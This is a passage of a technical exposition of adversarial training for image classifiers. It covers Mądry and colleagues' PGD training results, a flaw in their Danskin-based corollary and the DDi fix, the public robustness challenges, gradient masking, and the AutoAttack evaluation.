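The attack has to run again for each update because the worst input can change. In this example, the worst input is (0.75, 0.75) for each of the first eight updates. The eighth update makes the second weight slightly positive, about 0.055, so the attacker now does best by lowering both pixels, to (0.75, 0.25). The loss at the old attacked input is 0.093, while the true worst-case loss is 0.095. If training continued on the old input, the gap would roughly double with the next update. In a deep network, where a single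 update can switch many units on or off, attacked images probably become outdated much sooner.

### The loss curves

Mądry and colleagues' main evidence that the loop works on deep networks is two plots of the cross-entropy loss on attacked training images, over about 100,000 updates on MNIST and over 75,000 on CIFAR-10. Both curves fall steadily, and the CIFAR-10 curve also drops sharply several times, each time when the group reduced the step size of SGD. They concluded that the method consistently reduces the inner maximum, "thus producing an increasingly robust classifier".

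This fall in the loss was not guaranteed, because each update improves the network on one batch of attacked images but also changes the function that the next attack searches. The attack could have found new weaknesses as fast as training removed old ones, and the loss would then have fluctuated without a lasting decrease. Kurakin and colleagues had gotten no robustness from multi-step training on ImageNet. The curves show that on these two datasets the gains from one update mostly held up against the next attack.

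However, the curves plot the adversarial loss that PGD finds on training images, which is a lower bound on the true adversarial loss. A curve may fall because the network has become harder to fool, or because PGD has become worse at finding inputs that fool it. Even if PGD always found the maximum, the curves would cover only training images.

A falling training loss therefore indicates a robust classifier only if the attack comes close to the maximum loss and the result carries over to test images. Later researchers found training runs in which one of these conditions fails. The 2017 results already contain evidence on both.

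### Accuracy on test images

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. It had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% when the images were attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used a residual network, a deep network in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. They trained the original version and one with layers ten times as wide, augmenting the training images for both with random crops and flips. The table shows their results for the adversarially trained MNIST network and the wide CIFAR-10 network.

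| Images and attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, PGD | 100% | 100% |
| Test images, unaltered | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Test images, PGD as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Test images, strongest attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest attack on MNIST was the best of 20 PGD runs of 100 steps each. On CIFAR-10 it was a single run of 20 steps, and Mądry and colleagues write that other settings did not lower the accuracy significantly.

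These gains were large, since PGD had reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained wide network to 4.1% with seven steps and 3.5% with 20. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10, and by less than half a percentage point on MNIST.

The table also shows roughly how much accuracy is lost in each inference. On CIFAR-10 the network resisted PGD on every training image but on only half of the test images, a loss of 50 points from poor generalization. Replacing the training attack with the stronger one lowered accuracy by another 4.2 points. On MNIST the two losses were 6.8 and 3.9 points. The loss from the stronger attack is a minimum, because an even better attack might lower accuracy further.

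The adversarial loss, like the accuracy, differed greatly between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, the measured adversarial loss on training images ended at 0.0218. The attack used in training fooled the network on half of the test images, and a misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.693, so the average loss on attacked test images was at least 0.35, about sixteen times the training figure. If 0.0218 had been the true adversarial loss over all images, at most about 3% of them would have been vulnerable.

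Mądry and colleagues reasonably took the 100% training accuracy as an encouraging sign that the optimisation presented no serious obstacle. It also means that by the end of training, SGD had almost nothing left to correct on the CIFAR-10 training set, while half of the test images were still vulnerable to the same attack.

### Checks with other attacks

Mądry and colleagues tested both networks against attacks they had not used in training. On MNIST, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM. It was 92.7% under PGD aimed at particular wrong labels, compared with 93.2% under ordinary PGD with the same number of steps. They also ran PGD on a loss from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which compares the score of the correct label with the highest score among the wrong labels. Accuracy under this attack was 94.0% on MNIST, and 46.8% on CIFAR-10 with 30 steps.

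The agreement among the attacks is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent attacks would be. Most of them use the same search method and the same network's gradients, with a different loss or number of steps. If those gradients were misleading, these attacks would tend to fail together.

Transfer attacks provide a partly independent check for gradient masking, since it is a sign of masking when transferred images do more damage than white-box ones. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network passed this test. PGD images from a second network trained in the same way reduced its accuracy to 64.2%, while the best white-box attack reduced it to 45.8%. Images from an ordinarily trained copy hardly affected it, with accuracy at about 86%. On MNIST, no transferred attack brought accuracy below 95.4%. Passing this test makes gradient masking less likely but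 does not rule it out, because the transferred images may have been poor attacks.

*From adversarial examples to training robust models* repeats the experiment on a smaller scale, with an MNIST network of four convolutional layers and an ε of 0.1. After ten passes through the training data, ordinary training gave an error of 1.1% on clean test images and 71% under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training reduced the error under PGD to 2.8%. Between the second and tenth passes of adversarial training, the error on attacked images fell from 10.1% to 1.8% on the training set and from 6.2% to 2.8% on the test set, so training error indicated test error fairly well on this easier problem. Doubling the number of PGD steps, with or without a random start, changed the test error by less than 0.1 percentage points. The tutorial still warns that it is "incredibly easy" to do well against the attack used in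 training.

### A lower training loss and no robustness

Mądry and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 networks on unaltered images and on FGSM images. The table's last column gives each network's final average loss on the type of training images it learned from. The other columns give accuracy on the full test set at ε = 8/255.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Final training loss |
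|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Original, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| Original, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The wide network trained on FGSM images reached an adversarial training loss of 0.00557, about a quarter of the PGD-trained network's loss, but its test accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Poor generalization to new images cannot explain this gap, because both accuracies were measured on the same test set. The one-step FGSM attack had stopped finding high-loss inputs, so the training loss no longer reflected the true maximum loss.

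Two warning signs from earlier work appeared again. The network was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which Mądry and colleagues attribute to label leaking. Its accuracy was 95.1% on FGSM images computed with its own gradient, but only 53.7% on those computed on an ordinarily trained wide network. Adding a random step before FGSM had exposed the distorted gradients of the ImageNet model, but here it still left the accuracy at 95.0%.

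The same thing happened on MNIST. A network trained on FGSM images at ε = 0.3 correctly classified 92.9% of clean images, 99.9% of FGSM images and 0.0% of PGD images. FGSM training is less likely to fail this way when ε is small, because the loss is then often close to linear across the ball, so FGSM and PGD find similar images. Mądry and colleagues considered FGSM a reasonable training attack in that case.

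### How much capacity robustness needs

Capacity is the range of functions a network can represent, and it grows with the number of filters and units. A robust classifier may need more capacity than an ordinary one because it has to keep the whole cube around each training point on the correct side of the boundary, not just the point itself. A straight line that separates two sets of points may still cut through many of the cubes around them, in which case a robust boundary has to bend around those cubes.

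To test how network size affects robustness on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a very small network, with 2 and 4 filters in its convolutional layers and 64 units in its fully connected layer. They doubled all three numbers four times, ending with the network used in the main experiment. They trained each size on clean images, on FGSM images and on PGD images. With training on clean images, larger networks were somewhat more robust to one-step attacks, especially at small ε. With PGD training, the average loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew.

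The smallest networks trained with PGD ended up giving the same answer to every image, although they could learn to classify digits accurately with ordinary training. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth has a loss of log 10, about 2.30, on every image, and no attack can raise it. A network that reads unaltered digits well can have a far higher loss once PGD has altered the images. So if a network is too small to be both accurate and robust, it can reach a lower training loss by ignoring the input.

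Such a network is perfectly stable, because no change to an image affects its answer, but it is right only about one time in ten. Its adversarial loss may well have fallen to about 2.30 during training, so the level the loss reaches matters as well as its direction. Mądry and colleagues write that solving the min-max problem is not enough unless the final value is also small.

On CIFAR-10 the original network avoided this collapse, but its loss on PGD training images was still 1.11 at the end of training. Making the layers ten times as wide, which gives close to a hundred times as many weights, reduced that loss to 0.0218. Test accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3% on clean images, but only from 43.7% to 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

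Mądry and colleagues conclude that capacity is crucial for robustness. Their MNIST experiments support this, since small networks could not be trained against PGD. Their CIFAR-10 figures support only the narrower claim that capacity is crucial for fitting attacked training images. In the first version of the paper, they suggested that even larger networks would improve the CIFAR-10 results. In the 2018 conference version, they instead hoped for progress from understanding how adversarial training works and which techniques could complement it. The wide network already classified every attacked training image correctly, so a larger one could not have raised that accuracy, though it might have generalized better to test images.

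### The thresholds in the MNIST network

The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect its weights. In two adversarially trained copies, only 3 of the 32 first-layer filters were active, and each had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter only rescales the image. Adding a constant and applying the ReLU then turns each pixel value x into max(0, αx − β), where α and β are learned constants. The output is zero for every pixel darker than the threshold β/α.

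Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. On MNIST, almost every pixel is close to 0 (blank) or 1 (ink), and most are blank. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a blank pixel to 0.3 at most, so the filter still outputs zero and the change has no effect. The attacker can lower an ink pixel to 0.7, which reduces the output from 0.5 to 0.2.

Within the ℓ∞ ball, this protection holds against any attack algorithm, because no allowed change can push a blank pixel past the threshold. It depends on the threshold being more than ε above the value of the blank pixels, and in tests the network's accuracy dropped sharply when ε rose slightly above the 0.3 used in training.

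A classifier can't use this shortcut on colour photographs, because their pixel values are spread over the whole range and a threshold would destroy information it needs. This probably accounts for part of the difference between 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, and it makes the MNIST result a poor guide to other kinds of images.

The inspection found other differences from ordinary training. The filters in the second layer had sparser weights, and only the weights connected to the three working filters mattered. The output layer's biases, which are constants added to each digit's score, were strongly uneven, with a similar pattern in both copies. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack, and that the network had learned to predict them less readily. They then tried to build these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD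 attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

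## The mathematical argument for the gradient step and its correction in 2023

The 2017 training loop attacks an image, holds the attacked image fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the model's weights. The goal is to lower the highest loss anywhere in the ball, but a step that lowers the loss at one attacked image could raise it at another. Mądry and colleagues addressed this in an appendix, using a theorem that J. M. Danskin had published in the 1960s. They derived a corollary that a small enough step against the gradient at any worst-case input lowers the adversarial loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample showing that the corollary is false, although Danskin's theorem is correct.

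### Danskin's theorem

For a single image x with label y, let g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x+δ, y) be the loss after the change δ, and let φ(θ) be the maximum of g over the perturbation set S. The theorem has three conditions:

- S is nonempty and compact, which for changes to an image means closed and bounded.
- For every δ in S, g is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient ∇θg varies continuously with θ and δ together.

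Under these conditions φ has a slope in every direction h, given by

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta)$$

where S*(θ) is the set of all changes that reach the maximum. The slope is one-sided. It is the limit of (φ(θ + th) − φ(θ))/t as t shrinks to zero through positive values, so it describes a small step along h and not a step the opposite way.

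Compactness ensures that the maximum exists, and the ℓ∞ ball is compact. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), the attacker chooses a probability distribution over changes instead of a single change. The set of allowed distributions may not be compact, so the paper needs extra assumptions to justify the same kind of update.

If only one change δ* reaches the maximum, the formula reduces to h · ∇θg(θ, δ*) for every h. The slope is then linear in h, and φ is differentiable with gradient ∇θg(θ, δ*), the ordinary gradient at the attacked input. This gradient holds δ* fixed. The worst input moves when θ changes, but that movement has no first-order effect on the loss because δ* already maximizes it.

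The logistic classifier with w = (2, −1) confirms this. Only one input, (0.75, 0.75), maximises its loss, and the gradient with respect to w there is about (−0.241, −0.241). Differentiating the exact formula for the worst-case loss gives the same vector. If one weight were zero, several inputs would tie for the worst, because the attacker could move that pixel either way without changing the loss.

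### The sign error in Corollary A.2

Corollary A.2 in the 2017 paper states that if δ̄ is any maximiser and the gradient ∇θL(θ, x+δ̄, y) is not zero, then the negative of that gradient is a descent direction for φ, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers φ. The corollary does not require the maximiser to be unique.

The proof sets h equal to the positive gradient at δ̄ and applies Danskin's formula. The maximum over all maximisers is at least as large as the term for δ̄, so

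$$\varphi'(\theta; h) \ge h \cdot h = \|\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\bar\delta, y)\|_2^2 > 0$$

This is correct, and it shows that a step along the positive gradient raises φ. Mądry and colleagues then concluded that the opposite step lowers it. That would follow if φ were differentiable at θ, since reversing the direction would reverse the sign of the slope. When several maximisers tie, the slope in the opposite direction is

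$$\varphi'(\theta; -h) = -\min_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta)$$

It is negative only if the gradient at every maximiser has a positive inner product with h. The proof establishes this for δ̄ alone.

Cevher, a co-author of the 2023 paper, gives a counterexample with one parameter. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. (He writes the parameter as x.) At θ = 0, g is zero for every δ, so every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the corollary implies that −1 is a descent direction. But moving θ from 0 to −0.1 raises |θ| from 0 to 0.1.

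The same reasoning is valid when the inner search is for a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) studies attacks that alter both an input and a model, in which both searches minimise the same loss. Lowering a maximum requires lowering all the tied candidates, but lowering a minimum requires lowering only one, so the negative gradient at any one minimiser is enough.

Other papers adopted the claim. *TEAM* (2020), which proposes a new attack, repeats that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradients at maximisers of the inner problem give descent directions. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) presents the gradient of the maximum as the gradient at "the optimum", without a condition for cases where several points attain the maximum.

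### A descent direction that the update misses

In the |θ| example, the starting point was already the minimum, so no update could have helped. With two parameters, the rule can also fail when a better step exists. Suppose attacks A and B on the same image both reach the highest loss. The gradients with respect to the parameters are (2, 1) at A and (−1, 1) at B, and both losses are linear near the current parameters. The table shows how the losses change after different updates, each with a step size of 0.1.

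| Update | Loss at A | Loss at B | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against A's gradient | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Against B's gradient | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Along (0, −1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The update raises the adversarial loss whichever attack PGD finds, because the two gradients have a negative inner product. A smaller step size doesn't help, because a step of size t against A's gradient changes the loss at A by −5t and at B by +t, so the maximum rises by t for every positive t. Latorre and colleagues also stress that their result holds for any learning rate.

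Exact ties of this kind are rare in the sense that the corollary fails only on a set of parameters with zero volume. This is because, under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, φ is differentiable at almost every θ, and wherever it is differentiable, all the maximisers give the same gradient.

But near-ties can cause the same problem. If the parameters in the example start at (0.001, 0), A alone is the maximiser, with a loss of 0.002 against −0.001 at B. The negative gradient at A is now a descent direction, but only steps smaller than 0.003 lower the maximum. A step of 0.1 raises it from 0.002 to 0.099. Training also tends to create near-ties, since it lowers the highest peak until another is equally high. The 100,000 restarts in the 2017 experiment reached many separate maxima with similar losses, which suggests that near-ties are common in deep networks, but the experiment didn't measure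 whether the parameter gradients at those maxima conflict.

### Combining several attacks

The better direction in the example comes from mixing the two gradients. If A's gradient has weight λ and B's has weight 1 − λ, the mixture is (3λ − 1, 1). As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture traces the segment between the two gradients, which is their convex hull. The shortest vector on this segment is (0, 1), at λ = 1/3. A step in the opposite direction lowers both losses equally.

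This works for any number of tied maximisers. Let v be the shortest vector in the convex hull of their gradients. Every gradient G in the hull satisfies G · v ≥ ‖v‖², since otherwise mixing a little of G into v would shorten it. A small step along −v therefore lowers the loss at every tied maximiser, and −v is the direction of steepest descent. If v is zero, no direction has a negative slope, as with |θ| at zero, where the gradients range from −1 to 1.

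Latorre and colleagues turned this into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe its steps. For each batch, DDi runs M attacks from different starting points and computes the average parameter gradient Gₘ over the batch for each one. It then finds the weights

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha_m \ge 0,\ \sum_m \alpha_m = 1} \Big\| \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m G_m \Big\|_2^2$$

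and moves the parameters against the combined gradient, after dividing it by its own length. With ten attacks of seven steps each, an update would need 80 pairs of forward and backward passes, against eight for ordinary PGD training.

The ball may contain infinitely many maximisers, and DDi uses only M of them. Latorre and colleagues give conditions under which a finite set is enough to find the steepest direction. Without such conditions, a missing maximiser can lead DDi to the wrong direction. If the example had a third tied attack with gradient (0, −1), no direction would lower all three losses, but DDi using only A and B would still step along (0, −1) and raise the third loss.

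Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD training on a synthetic problem with a two-dimensional loss surface and on CIFAR-10. They report that DDi found better directions than PGD. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training, and training was more stable. Cevher's slides show this experiment with a ResNet-18 trained for 200 passes through the data. The version of the abstract that they deposited with their university limits the early gain to networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation. This is a much narrower result than higher final robustness on the networks people usually train.

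In text classification, a detail of DDi made a model look more robust than it was. Raina, Cevher and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They ran PGD on the word vectors. Under Textfooler, an attack that replaces words, the ordinarily trained model classified 17.8% of reviews correctly and the DDi-trained model 56.5%. But the DDi model gave almost every answer a probability near 100%, so replacing a word barely changed the probabilities and the attack had little to guide its search.

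Raina and colleagues then divided the model's output scores by a constant fitted on held-out reviews, which made the probabilities less extreme without changing any answer. They attacked the rescaled model and tested the resulting reviews on the original one, whose accuracy fell to 18.4%. Plain PGD training had reached 19.9% without this rescaling. They traced the overconfidence to the division by the gradient's length, since it appeared in ordinary training with that division but not in DDi without it. A fair comparison on images would therefore have to treat the gradient's length the same way in both methods. These results don't establish that the CIFAR-10 gain was false, because the inputs and attacks were different.

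### Why plain adversarial training may work anyway

Cevher adds that in practice "the lack of descent does not seem to matter". The example with attacks A and B suggests one reason. After the bad update against A's gradient, B has the highest loss, so the next update uses B's gradient and lowers that loss. With a step size of 0.1, the maximum loss goes from 0 to 0.1, then to −0.1, then to −0.3. Three steps along (0, −1) would also have reached −0.3. The three updates used A's gradient once and B's twice, the same proportions as in the shortest vector. Choosing a new attack at each step therefore produced the right mixture over time, although the first update raised the maximum loss.

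This depends on both attacks staying in place while the parameters move. In a deep network, the losses are curved and new maximisers can appear. The argument is more general if g is convex in θ for every δ, since the gradient at any one maximiser is then a subgradient of φ, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes. A small enough step against a subgradient moves the parameters closer to every point with a lower φ, even when φ rises. In the example, the bad update reduces the distance to (0, −1) from 1 to about 0.92. But a deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters, and guarantees over many steps need further assumptions.

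Even without an attacker, SGD normally fails to lower the loss at some updates, because a step that lowers the loss on one batch can raise the average over the training set. Near-ties add another source of bad steps, and their importance depends on how often such steps occur and how much they raise the loss.

Latorre and colleagues report as a limitation that PGD training, the simpler method, still performs better than DDi on common networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and that current theory can't explain this. Neither feature fits the theory well. ReLU units violate the differentiability condition. Batch normalisation, when it uses statistics from the current batch, makes the loss on one image depend on the others, so the inner maximisation no longer splits into a separate problem for each image.

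### Maximisers at the kinks of ReLU networks

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that ReLU and max-pooling units break the theorem's conditions, but argued that training would never encounter the problematic points because they have measure zero, meaning zero total volume. This is reasonable for an input chosen at random, but an attacked input is found by a search, which can lead straight to one of these points.

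In the one-pixel network from the earlier example where FGSM fails, the small-step attack started from zero settles exactly where a ReLU unit switches on. Near that point the margin is 1 − δ + 3 max(0, δ − b), where the threshold b is 0.1.

Suppose training adjusts b while the attacked input stays at δ = 0.1. Raising b by 0.01 leaves the margin there at 0.9, and lowering b by 0.01 raises it by 0.03. When the attack runs again, the attacked input moves with the kink, and the lowest nearby margin is 1 − b, which changes by 0.01 in either case. Neither one-sided slope at the fixed input matches the slope of the lowest nearby margin. Many implementations set the derivative of a ReLU to zero at the kink, and training with that convention would leave b unchanged.

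In practice PGD usually stops slightly to one side of a kink, so successive updates may use the slope on one side and then the slope on the other. These slopes may average out well enough, but the measure-zero argument doesn't prove that they do. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of Danskin's theorem for non-smooth losses, in which a set of generalised gradients replaces the single gradient. Finding a member of that set still requires at least one exact solution of the inner maximisation.

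### Gradients at the wrong maximum

PGD doesn't guarantee an exact solution to the inner maximization. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* concedes that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" for this reason, but observes that adversarial training works in practice. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that the quality of the inner solution directly affects the classifier's robustness, and that researchers had not thoroughly studied it. In an example from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, using the wrong inner solution gives a gradient of zero, and training stops.

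A wrong solution can also send training in the wrong direction. Give the one-pixel network an adjustable slope a, so that its full margin is

$$m(\delta) = 1 - a\delta + 3\max(0, \delta - 0.1) - 4\max(0, -\delta - 0.1)$$

Setting a = 1 gives the earlier network, in which the attack starting from zero stops at δ = 0.1 and misses the worst case at δ = −0.5. Lowering a raises the margin at δ = 0.1 but reduces it at δ = −0.5. The table shows how both margins and the logistic loss change if an update lowers a to 0.8.

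| Input | Margin before | Margin after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1, found by the attack | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.341 | 0.335 |
| δ = −0.5, true worst case | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.744 | 0.798 |

The measured adversarial loss falls while the true worst-case loss rises. Random starts help because 40% of them lead to the worst case, δ = −0.5. The gradient there is larger and pushes a in the opposite direction, so the average update would raise a and lower the true worst-case loss. If far fewer starts reached the worst case, the average update could point in the wrong direction.

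Mądry and colleagues gave a different argument for cases where PGD finds only a local maximum. They applied the theorem to a subset S′ of S on which that local maximum is the global maximum. The gradient, they argued, is then a descent direction for an attacker restricted to S′. If the input found fools the network, SGD lowers the loss at that adversarial example and so makes progress.

This argument has the same error as Corollary A.2 unless the maximiser is unique within S′. One can always make it unique by shrinking S′, if necessary to the single change that PGD found. But the argument then shows only that a small gradient step on one fixed input lowers the loss on that input, which is also true of ordinary training. In the one-pixel network, for example, S′ could be the interval from 0 to 0.5. The update lowers the worst-case loss on that interval but raises it over the whole ball.

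S′ also depends on the image, the current parameters and the random start, so each update may lower the maximum over a different subset. A sequence of such improvements need not lower any single objective. A proof that the adversarial loss falls would have to bound how much an update can raise the loss on the rest of the ball, and the 2017 argument doesn't do this. In their main text, Mądry and colleagues admitted that the theorem's exact assumptions don't hold and relied on their falling loss curves, which show only the losses that PGD found.

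## Tests of the 2017 result with stronger attacks and exact verification

The 2017 loss curves and accuracy figures came from attacks that the network's designers had chosen and run, and a better attack could have lowered the accuracy. Mądry and colleagues wrote that secure neural networks were "within reach" and invited other researchers to attack their network.

### The public challenges

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran one contest for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. In *MNIST challenge* (2017), they gave entrants the training code and the architecture but kept the weights secret. Entrants submitted an altered copy of the 10,000 test images, with each pixel changed by at most 0.3. The organisers also published a fingerprint of the model file so that anyone could later check that they had not swapped the network.

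Without the weights, entrants mostly relied on transfer attacks. The best MNIST entry, which used a second neural network to generate the changes to the images, left the secret network 92.76% accurate. For CIFAR-10, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) list only their own transfer attacks in *CIFAR10 challenge*. The best of these left the network 63.39% accurate.

In late 2017 the organisers released the weights and began to rank white-box attacks. The table gives some of the MNIST results.

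| White-box attack on the MNIST network | Date | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

The organisers stopped accepting MNIST entries in May 2022. In almost four years, the best submitted attack had fooled the network on 162 more images than PGD with 50 restarts. A single PGD run had failed on 452 of the images where the best attack succeeded.

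The CIFAR-10 network held up about as well. A 20-step PGD attack left it 47.04% accurate in December 2017, and by August 2018 the best entry had lowered its accuracy to 44.71%. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) lowered it to 44.03% in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) reports 44.00%, using an attack whose starting points are chosen to make the network's outputs differ. That attack took 3,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 180,000 for Gowal and colleagues' attack.

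These results fit the 2017 conjecture that no first-order attack finds much better maxima than PGD, provided PGD is run with many restarts. A single PGD run, which is all that training uses, overstated the accuracy of both networks by three to five points.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that only queries the network, without access to its gradient. On MNIST it reduced accuracy to 91.47%, lower than a single 100-step run of white-box PGD did, and needed an average of 233 queries per fooled image. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy to 47.16%, almost the same as 20-step PGD. A black-box attack that does this well compared with white-box PGD is a possible sign of gradient masking.

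### Gradient masking and the defences of 2018

Under gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the network's gradient doesn't lead an attacker to them. Scaling up the weights of the linear classifier with w = (2, −1) can produce this effect. At the input (1, 0.5) its margin is 1.5, and an attacker who may move each pixel by slightly more than 0.5 can fool it. Multiplying both weights by 100 raises the margin to 150 without changing any of the classifier's answers. The gradient of the loss contains the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ), which falls from about 0.18 to about 10⁻⁶⁵, and standard single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero. PGD steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, so with a zero gradient it stays at the original input, and the classifier appears perfectly robust even though it is exactly as vulnerable as before.

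*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on what it calls obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's design.

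They worked out an attack for each way of hiding the gradient. Some defences cleaned up the image with a step g that has no usable derivative. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can run the network with g in place and treat g as the identity only when computing the gradient. Other defences added randomness, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A few passed the image through a long optimisation loop, which made the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can then write the image as h(z), where h is a function whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, and search over z instead.

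These attacks reduced six of the seven defences to an accuracy of 9% or less. For three of those six, accuracy was measured without the adversarial training that the designers had combined with the defence. The seventh defence, on MNIST, kept an accuracy of 55%.

The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy, the highest of any CIFAR-10 defence in the group. Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted the published claims and concluded that the method does not obfuscate gradients. They added that it was hard to apply to ImageNet, and that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against other kinds. The ninth defence, also a form of adversarial training, used examples from an earlier network and single-step attacks. It kept 15% accuracy at half the ε.

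The same paper lists five signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks without any limit on the change still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat passing all five checks as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list is not a conclusive test.

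Athalye and colleagues' favourable verdict in 2018 also did not cover the PGD-trained MNIST network. If a defence claimed robustness on both MNIST and a harder dataset, they tested it only on the harder one.

### AutoAttack

Breaking a defence in this way took expert work on each design. Most published robustness figures came from the defence's own designers, who ran PGD with settings they chose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so that nobody has to tune them. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

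Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size. Croce and Hein give several reasons for this. A fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, and its value strongly affects the result. With most fixed steps the loss also levels off after a few iterations, so an evaluation with 1,000 steps may be no stronger than one with 50. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, works as follows:

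1. Start with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole cube, and add some of the previous movement to each step.
2. Stop at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps.
3. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it also if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not cut last time.
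4. After halving, go back to the best point so far and continue from there.

The attack therefore searches widely at first and then more and more locally. The user only has to choose the number of steps.

One version maximises cross-entropy. The other maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed to resist the scaling trick described above. Logits are the raw scores z that the network computes before the softmax. With y the correct label and π the ordering of the labels from highest to lowest score,

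$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the ratio, because the numerator and denominator both grow by the same factor. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn.

The remaining two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change to the input that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that bring the input closer to being misclassified. It uses only the network's output scores and at most 5,000 queries.

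Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network, and the drop was more than 10 points for 13. The table shows six of the networks, all for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 challenge network | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
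| Engstrom, ResNet-50 | 53.29% | 51.72% | 49.25% |
| Hendrycks, with pre-training | 57.4% | 57.23% | 54.92% |
| Carmon, with additional data | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |

The first four used adversarial training with PGD or a close variant, and they lost between 2.5 and 4.0 points. The last two lost most or all of their claimed robustness. Several defences that had been reported to beat the 2017 network turned out to be less robust than it.

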